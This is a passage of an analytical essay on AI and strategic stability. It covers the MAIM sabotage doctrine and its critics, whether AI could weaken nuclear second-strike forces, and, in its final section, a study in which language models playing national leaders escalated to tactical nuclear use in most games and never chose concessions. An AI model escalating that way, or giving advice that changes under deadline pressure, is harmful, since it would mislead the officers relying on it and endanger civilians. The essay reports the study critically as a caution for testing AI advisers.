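One of the RAND objections is that sabotage may be too small a loss to deter anyone. A government loses its AI program whether it gives the program up or rivals sabotage it, so it might as well try. Suppose a bid for AI dominance requires an investment of K, brings G if it succeeds, and brings nothing if rivals sabotage it, which they do with probability q. If giving up also brings nothing, the bid is worthwhile unless q is greater than 1 − K/G. If G is 1,000 times K, sabotage has to work more than 99.9 percent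 of the time to deter the bid, whereas a 0.1 percent chance of retaliation was enough in the earlier nuclear illustration.

Hendrycks and Khoja partly answer this, because they would aim the threat only at especially dangerous methods, such as an intelligence recursion, and let other AI research continue. Suppose this safer research is worth B, and a government that provoked sabotage would lose it too. Holding back is then the better choice when q is greater than 1 − (B + K)/G. If B is half of G, sabotage only has to work about half the time. That is much more achievable, but the safer research must be worth a lot compared with dominance, and rivals must leave it alone.

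They also argue that MAIM would be useful even against a government determined to continue its AI project. Small acts of sabotage would show that its rivals were serious, and protecting the project would use up money and time. If the government still refused to negotiate, other states could consider "sober next steps". These presumably include force, in which case much of the deterrent would be the fear of war with a nuclear power, which the saboteur would have to fear too.

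Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates the view of RAND researchers that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think the targets are more vulnerable, because advanced AI needs enormous data centers that give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most AI companies have poor security, and the supply of the best chips is easy to interrupt. They are probably right that a capable state could delay a project, but it is less clear that it could delay one for long, or keep doing so as the other side adapted.

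Rivals would also need to know when to act. Peter Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists things that help nuclear deterrence, including a clear red line and an attack that everyone can see. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* notes that *Superintelligence Strategy* does not define its red line precisely. Hendrycks later gave the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. That is clearer, but a rival would still have to detect this inside a private data center. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that such progress is harder to observe than *Superintelligence Strategy* admits.

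One critic, David Abecassis, thinks AI that recursively improves itself could reach superintelligence in days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months or years. They also argue that vague red lines can still work. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out. But an attack that took down a power grid would be obvious. A state that is unsure whether its rival has crossed a line in AI research has a harder choice, because if it waits for better evidence, it might act too late.

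For the same reason, the RAND researchers feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would study the other's research for signs of danger and would be likely to misread them. They added that a state able to reach superintelligence before its rivals struck could then prevent the strike. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They want governments to discuss red lines, agree on stages of escalation and allow inspections, so that fewer attacks start by mistake. Their point about the source of the danger is fair, but a public doctrine of sabotage could still make attacks more likely if governments prepared for it and the inspections never took place.

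Two of Wildeford's tests, a second-strike capability and knowing who attacked, are less relevant to MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja say it needs neither, because the sabotage comes first and can deter even if nobody knows who did it. They call the comparison with MAD a teaching aid and say their argument rests on the features of AI. They still point out that MAD helped prevent nuclear war even when its assumptions were under strain, but that record offers little evidence about a strategy based on striking first.

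The record of attacks on nuclear programs is a more direct test of the idea that great powers will not tolerate a rival's dangerous new technology. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, which included airstrikes in June 2025. Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. The United States did not attack the Soviet program before 1949, even though it alone had the bomb, and it considered attacking China's program but let China test a weapon in 1964. This restraint counts against the idea but does not refute it, because a Soviet or Chinese bomb threatened to end American superiority, while a superintelligence might threaten American survival.

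### Sabotage or resilience

Later work from RAND draws a different lesson from the Cold War. Mazarr argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of MAD. The Cold War was stable, he says, because neither side could gain by striking first, and a policy of striking AI projects first gives up that advantage. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programs, watch each other closely, avoid falling far behind, and disperse and harden their data centers. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also argue for resilience based on what stabilized the Cold War. They would add defenses against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons.

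*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) gives some reason to doubt that promises would hold. Root models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would gain from cooperating. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but both sides choose sabotage. The prospect of "wonder weapons" or preemptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Repeating the game also makes it worse, although repetition often helps players cooperate. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it. The model supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that rivals will be tempted to sabotage each other, but in the basic game they carry out the sabotage, while under MAIM the threat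 of it is meant to be enough.

Mazarr and Hendrycks disagree most sharply about protecting data centers. Mazarr thinks protection would make the United States and China both feel safer, much as missile submarines reassured rivals during the Cold War. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see it as preparation for a bid for dominance. The submarine comparison works if AI projects are like retaliatory forces, which protect their owner without letting it conquer anyone. But if a project could produce a decisive advantage, protecting it would be closer to building a shield before a first strike. Mazarr considers such a sudden advantage unlikely because he expects AI to improve gradually and unevenly, with years between many discoveries and their practical use. He also judged, in early 2026, that neither country was yet acting as if such an advantage were close.

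## Whether AI could break or strengthen nuclear deterrence

AI would give a state a decisive advantage over a nuclear rival only if it removed the rival's second-strike capability, or convinced both governments that it had. Until then, even a much richer state has to be careful. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, gave two examples in a March 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the combined economies of the United States and South Korea are about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet neither Russia nor North Korea gives way on the matters it cares about most.

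Beliefs about whether a disarming first strike would work matter because nobody can rehearse one. The leading state may attack and fail if it alone believes the strike would work. If only the weaker state believes this, it may surrender to a bluff or fire first.

### The American monopoly, 1945–49

The United States could not use its monopoly on the bomb to dictate terms to the Soviet Union, partly because it had so few bombs: nine in mid-1946, 13 a year later, and about 50 when the Berlin blockade began in 1948. It took 39 men more than two days to assemble a single bomb. In 1949 a Pentagon committee estimated that even a successful atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself force a surrender, or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

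Winter-Levy adds that American leaders did not want another war and doubted that the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack. American restraint outlasted the shortage of bombs, so these political limits were probably important. But the monopoly is an imperfect guide to AI because the United States could not quickly turn its lead into a large arsenal, whereas fast and cheap production might be the main military benefit of advanced AI.

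### How good a first strike must be

If a country has 300 warheads and an attacker destroys each one independently with probability p, an average of 300 × (1 − p) warheads survive, and the chance that none survive is p^300.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | about 1 in 5 million |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |

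An attacker that is 99 percent effective would therefore still face retaliation 19 times out of 20.

In reality, warheads on the same submarine survive or are lost together. If all 300 were on three submarines, and the attacker had a 99 percent chance of sinking each submarine, an average of three warheads would still survive, but the chance that none survived would be 97 percent. The number of separate targets therefore matters more than the number of warheads. This is a worry for Britain, which keeps its whole nuclear force on submarines.

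A shared command network makes the warheads even more likely to fail together. Suppose the attacker destroys 95 percent of them and also has a 30 percent chance of disabling the network, so that nobody can order the rest to launch. The average number available for retaliation falls only from 15 to 10.5, but the chance of no retaliation rises from one in 5 million to 30 percent. Shared weaknesses can also hurt the attacker, since one type of decoy that fools its software could save dozens of launchers.

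Strategists disagree about whether a first strike has to be perfect. Most academics think a few surviving warheads are enough to deter. American policy has long favored "damage limitation", which assumes that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If leaders think this way, AI could weaken deterrence well before it made a perfect strike possible.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

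An attacker could defeat a nuclear deterrent by destroying the weapons before they are launched, cutting off the orders to launch them, or shooting down the missiles in flight. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably survive all three threats if AI improves gradually. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is less confident. He thinks the main obstacle to doing this has always been expense, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware by a factor of ten.

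Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies rely mostly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar, which can sometimes detect the wake of a submerged submarine. Pimpale imagines large fleets of radar and laser satellites finding submarines and underwater drones then following them. He estimates that the lasers could reach 200 meters deep in clear weather, which looks optimistic. Even in the clearest ocean water, only a percent or two of blue light gets that deep, and the laser pulse also has to travel back up.

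The defender could jam or sabotage the sensors, play recordings of submarines as decoys, and keep its submarines near home, as Russia and China generally do. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Winter-Levy also notes that from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. So a defender can fall behind for years, but the Americans never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet force at once.

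Mobile launchers, the missile-carrying trucks that Russia and China use, look like a better target for AI. The United States probably already has more satellite images than its analysts can study, and photographs from military parades could help train software to recognize the trucks. An attacker would also need fewer warheads to cover a smaller search area. Lalwani says launchers can move at night or under cloud, but satellite radar works in both conditions, so Pimpale's satellites would remove much of that protection. Dummy vehicles and nets over roads would still help protect the launchers. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that after finding a launcher, the attacker must still pass on its location and hit it before it moves.

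### Disabling command networks

The American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Better AI would do little against a bunker 700 meters underground, which is hard to destroy even when its location is known. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten such networks, and also the hardest to assess. Even a short delay in the enemy's response could give an attacker time to hunt for launchers. Pimpale doubts anyone could take over a warning system outright, but he thinks attackers could use software vulnerabilities to confuse or slow it. Anthropic's Mythos model has shown how well AI can find such vulnerabilities.

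An attacker would probably need to break into the network long before a war and stay there. If the defender noticed, it might conclude that a first strike was coming. The attacker also could not test its malware on the real network, and the defender would be using AI to find and fix the flaws the malware exploited.

Some countries have prepared to retaliate even if their leaders are dead. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order a nuclear response. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter. Horowitz says that, by most accounts, it would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. Such arrangements make nuclear forces less vulnerable to the loss of the command network they share, but they also loosen control over the weapons.

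### Missile defense

Missile defense has to stop warheads traveling at about 20 times the speed of sound, usually within 30 minutes of launch. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop a North Korean attack, but not a Russian one. AI could help predict trajectories and tell warheads from decoys. A rival could respond by adding decoys, attacking the defenses, or using other delivery methods, such as the nuclear-armed underwater drone Russia is developing.

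Missile defenses are more useful after a first strike. If the attacker destroys 95 percent of 300 warheads and its interceptors stop 90 percent of the rest, only 1.5 get through on average, and the chance that none does is 22 percent. Interceptors that could not protect against the full arsenal could therefore make a first strike much more tempting.

Pimpale compares the two sides' spending using a cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel out each dollar the other spends. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the attacker has a large cost advantage. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile still cost $1 million, the defender would have that advantage instead.

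But that would be a hundredfold cut, and Pimpale predicts a tenfold one. That would make the interceptor cost the same as the missile, which would be a large change, but the rival could still compete by adding cheap decoys. Even the tenfold cut looks ambitious. At two rocket companies he examined, research, development and administration make up 50 to 70 percent of spending. If AI did all that work for nothing, costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold cut, AI would also have to eliminate most of the cost of manufacturing. Pimpale gives some reason to think this is possible, since a satellite part that sells for over $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of materials. His forecast is plausible, but it depends on AI cutting costs well beyond the office work it already does.

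### How fast rivals adapt

Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on how quickly AI progress turns into a military advantage and how quickly threatened states adapt. He and Lalwani expect adaptation to keep up, because governments care enormously about their nuclear forces and many countermeasures are simple. China, for example, does not need AI as good as America's to put nets over its roads. Pimpale expects adaptation to fail because the leading AI country's costs would fall while its rival's stayed the same, so each new silo or submarine would cost the rival more to build than it would cost the leader to defeat.

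This would require a lasting lead in AI, because satellites and interceptors take years to build even if AI designs them quickly, and a rival that gets similar AI two years later will find its own costs falling. Rivals would also see the satellites and interceptors being deployed. AI that found a rival's missile launchers in data the United States already collects would be harder to notice, and could leave the rival vulnerable before it knew.

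Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the better case for the next few years, because a disarming strike would have to work against every type of weapon at once. They accept that a very rapid takeoff, with AI going from below human level to far above it in weeks or months, could change their conclusion. Even then, they say, armies would need time to test and adopt the new technology, and a president told that AI had located every Chinese weapon might not believe it. These points are reasonable, but they rely on slow institutions or cautious leaders, which are less reassuring than an arsenal that can survive a first strike.

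### The danger of fear alone

A government that fears for its arsenal may change its behavior years before any rival can destroy it. It could build more launchers and decoys, which would be expensive but fairly safe. Other responses are quicker and more dangerous.

Launch on warning means firing when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead lands. This protects missiles in silos but makes false alarms much more dangerous. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. Another officer, under pressure to launch within minutes, might have passed on the alarm.

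A government might also let junior commanders launch without orders, in case an attack cuts off the capital. That makes retaliation more certain, but more people could then start a nuclear war by mistake. Winter-Levy mentions smaller changes that also carry risks, such as driving mobile launchers faster or communicating with them less often.

Finally, a state that expects to become vulnerable may attack while it still can. It could target the rival's satellites or AI data centers, as states might under MAIM, or in the worst case the rival's nuclear forces. The rival might notice the preparations and strike first. This could happen even if neither state has a perfect first strike, so it is a more immediate danger than the disarming attack Pimpale describes.

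### How AI could strengthen deterrence

Better warning could make false alarms less dangerous. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) suggests that AI could improve how warning systems process, verify and present information. Horowitz adds that faster detection would give leaders more time to think. But developers would have to train the AI on simulations because there are no records of real nuclear attacks. People also tend to trust machines too much (automation bias). In 2003, false confidence in a Patriot missile battery's identification system led to friendly fire. AI would be safest as an extra check on alarms, with officers still free to doubt it.

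AI could also help defenders hide. Lalwani cites Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that AI could improve military deception enough to offset better surveillance. Software could plan unpredictable routes for launchers, for example, or design more convincing decoys. AI could also help engineers find weaknesses in command networks before an enemy does. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for safety reviews in every country with nuclear weapons.

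AI could also help verify treaties. Gaddis listed satellites as one source of stability, and AI could use their images to count more launchers, more often. The same images could help an attacker, but an attacker needs to know where each launcher is now, while an inspector needs to know how many exist. A treaty could therefore allow accurate counts without revealing current positions.

Some ways of strengthening deterrence would make accidents more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. In their earlier survey experiments, automated threats seemed to gain credibility because humans had less control over them. Like Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, these threats have the drawback that they work only if the danger is real.

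How governments use AI in their nuclear forces may depend on how secure they feel. Horowitz argues that states confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways. Automation offers speed and endurance but is less reliable, and a state that trusts its submarines to survive a first strike has little reason to accept that tradeoff. The United States has promised to keep a human involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and planned for its B-21 bomber to have a crew. Horowitz expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted by automation.

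Horowitz acknowledges that the evidence for this is thin. Russia is an awkward case, because it has a huge and varied arsenal but is developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Horowitz attributes the drone to Russia's weakness in conventional forces. Russian leaders have also long worried that American missile defenses will improve, an explanation that fits his theory better. If he is right, a state that threatens its rival's second strike gives that rival a reason to automate, which makes both countries less safe.

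The United States, Britain, France and China have all promised, in some form, to keep human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but these promises offer limited protection. A person could formally approve every launch and still rely entirely on a machine's advice. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls human control necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on what it means or how to enforce it.

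### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how AI models behave in a nuclear crisis. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, which ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear moves had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally escalating further.

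Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of the games. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling. The 95 percent figure may be somewhat too high, because he counted every action at or above limited nuclear use on his scale, and two of the higher options are only threats or preparations to attack cities. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused the other two after GPT-5.2 had picked less extreme options. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

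The game encouraged escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score. Two of the three all-out wars happened in a scenario where the models were told that whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate". Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, but the models may simply have been trying to win under the rules he gave them.

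The study is therefore weak evidence of how often states would use nuclear weapons. It had no human players for comparison, and newer models have since replaced the ones Payne tested. However, he cites an earlier study in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, so the rules may not fully explain the results.

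The results are more useful as a warning about testing AI advisers. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in about one in six of its open-ended games, but in every game with a deadline. The scenarios differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain all of the difference. Nobody proposes letting language models decide on nuclear strikes, as Payne says, but militaries already use AI for analysis. If a model gave cautious advice in an exercise without a deadline, an officer would have little reason to expect the same advice in a crisis with an hour left to decide.
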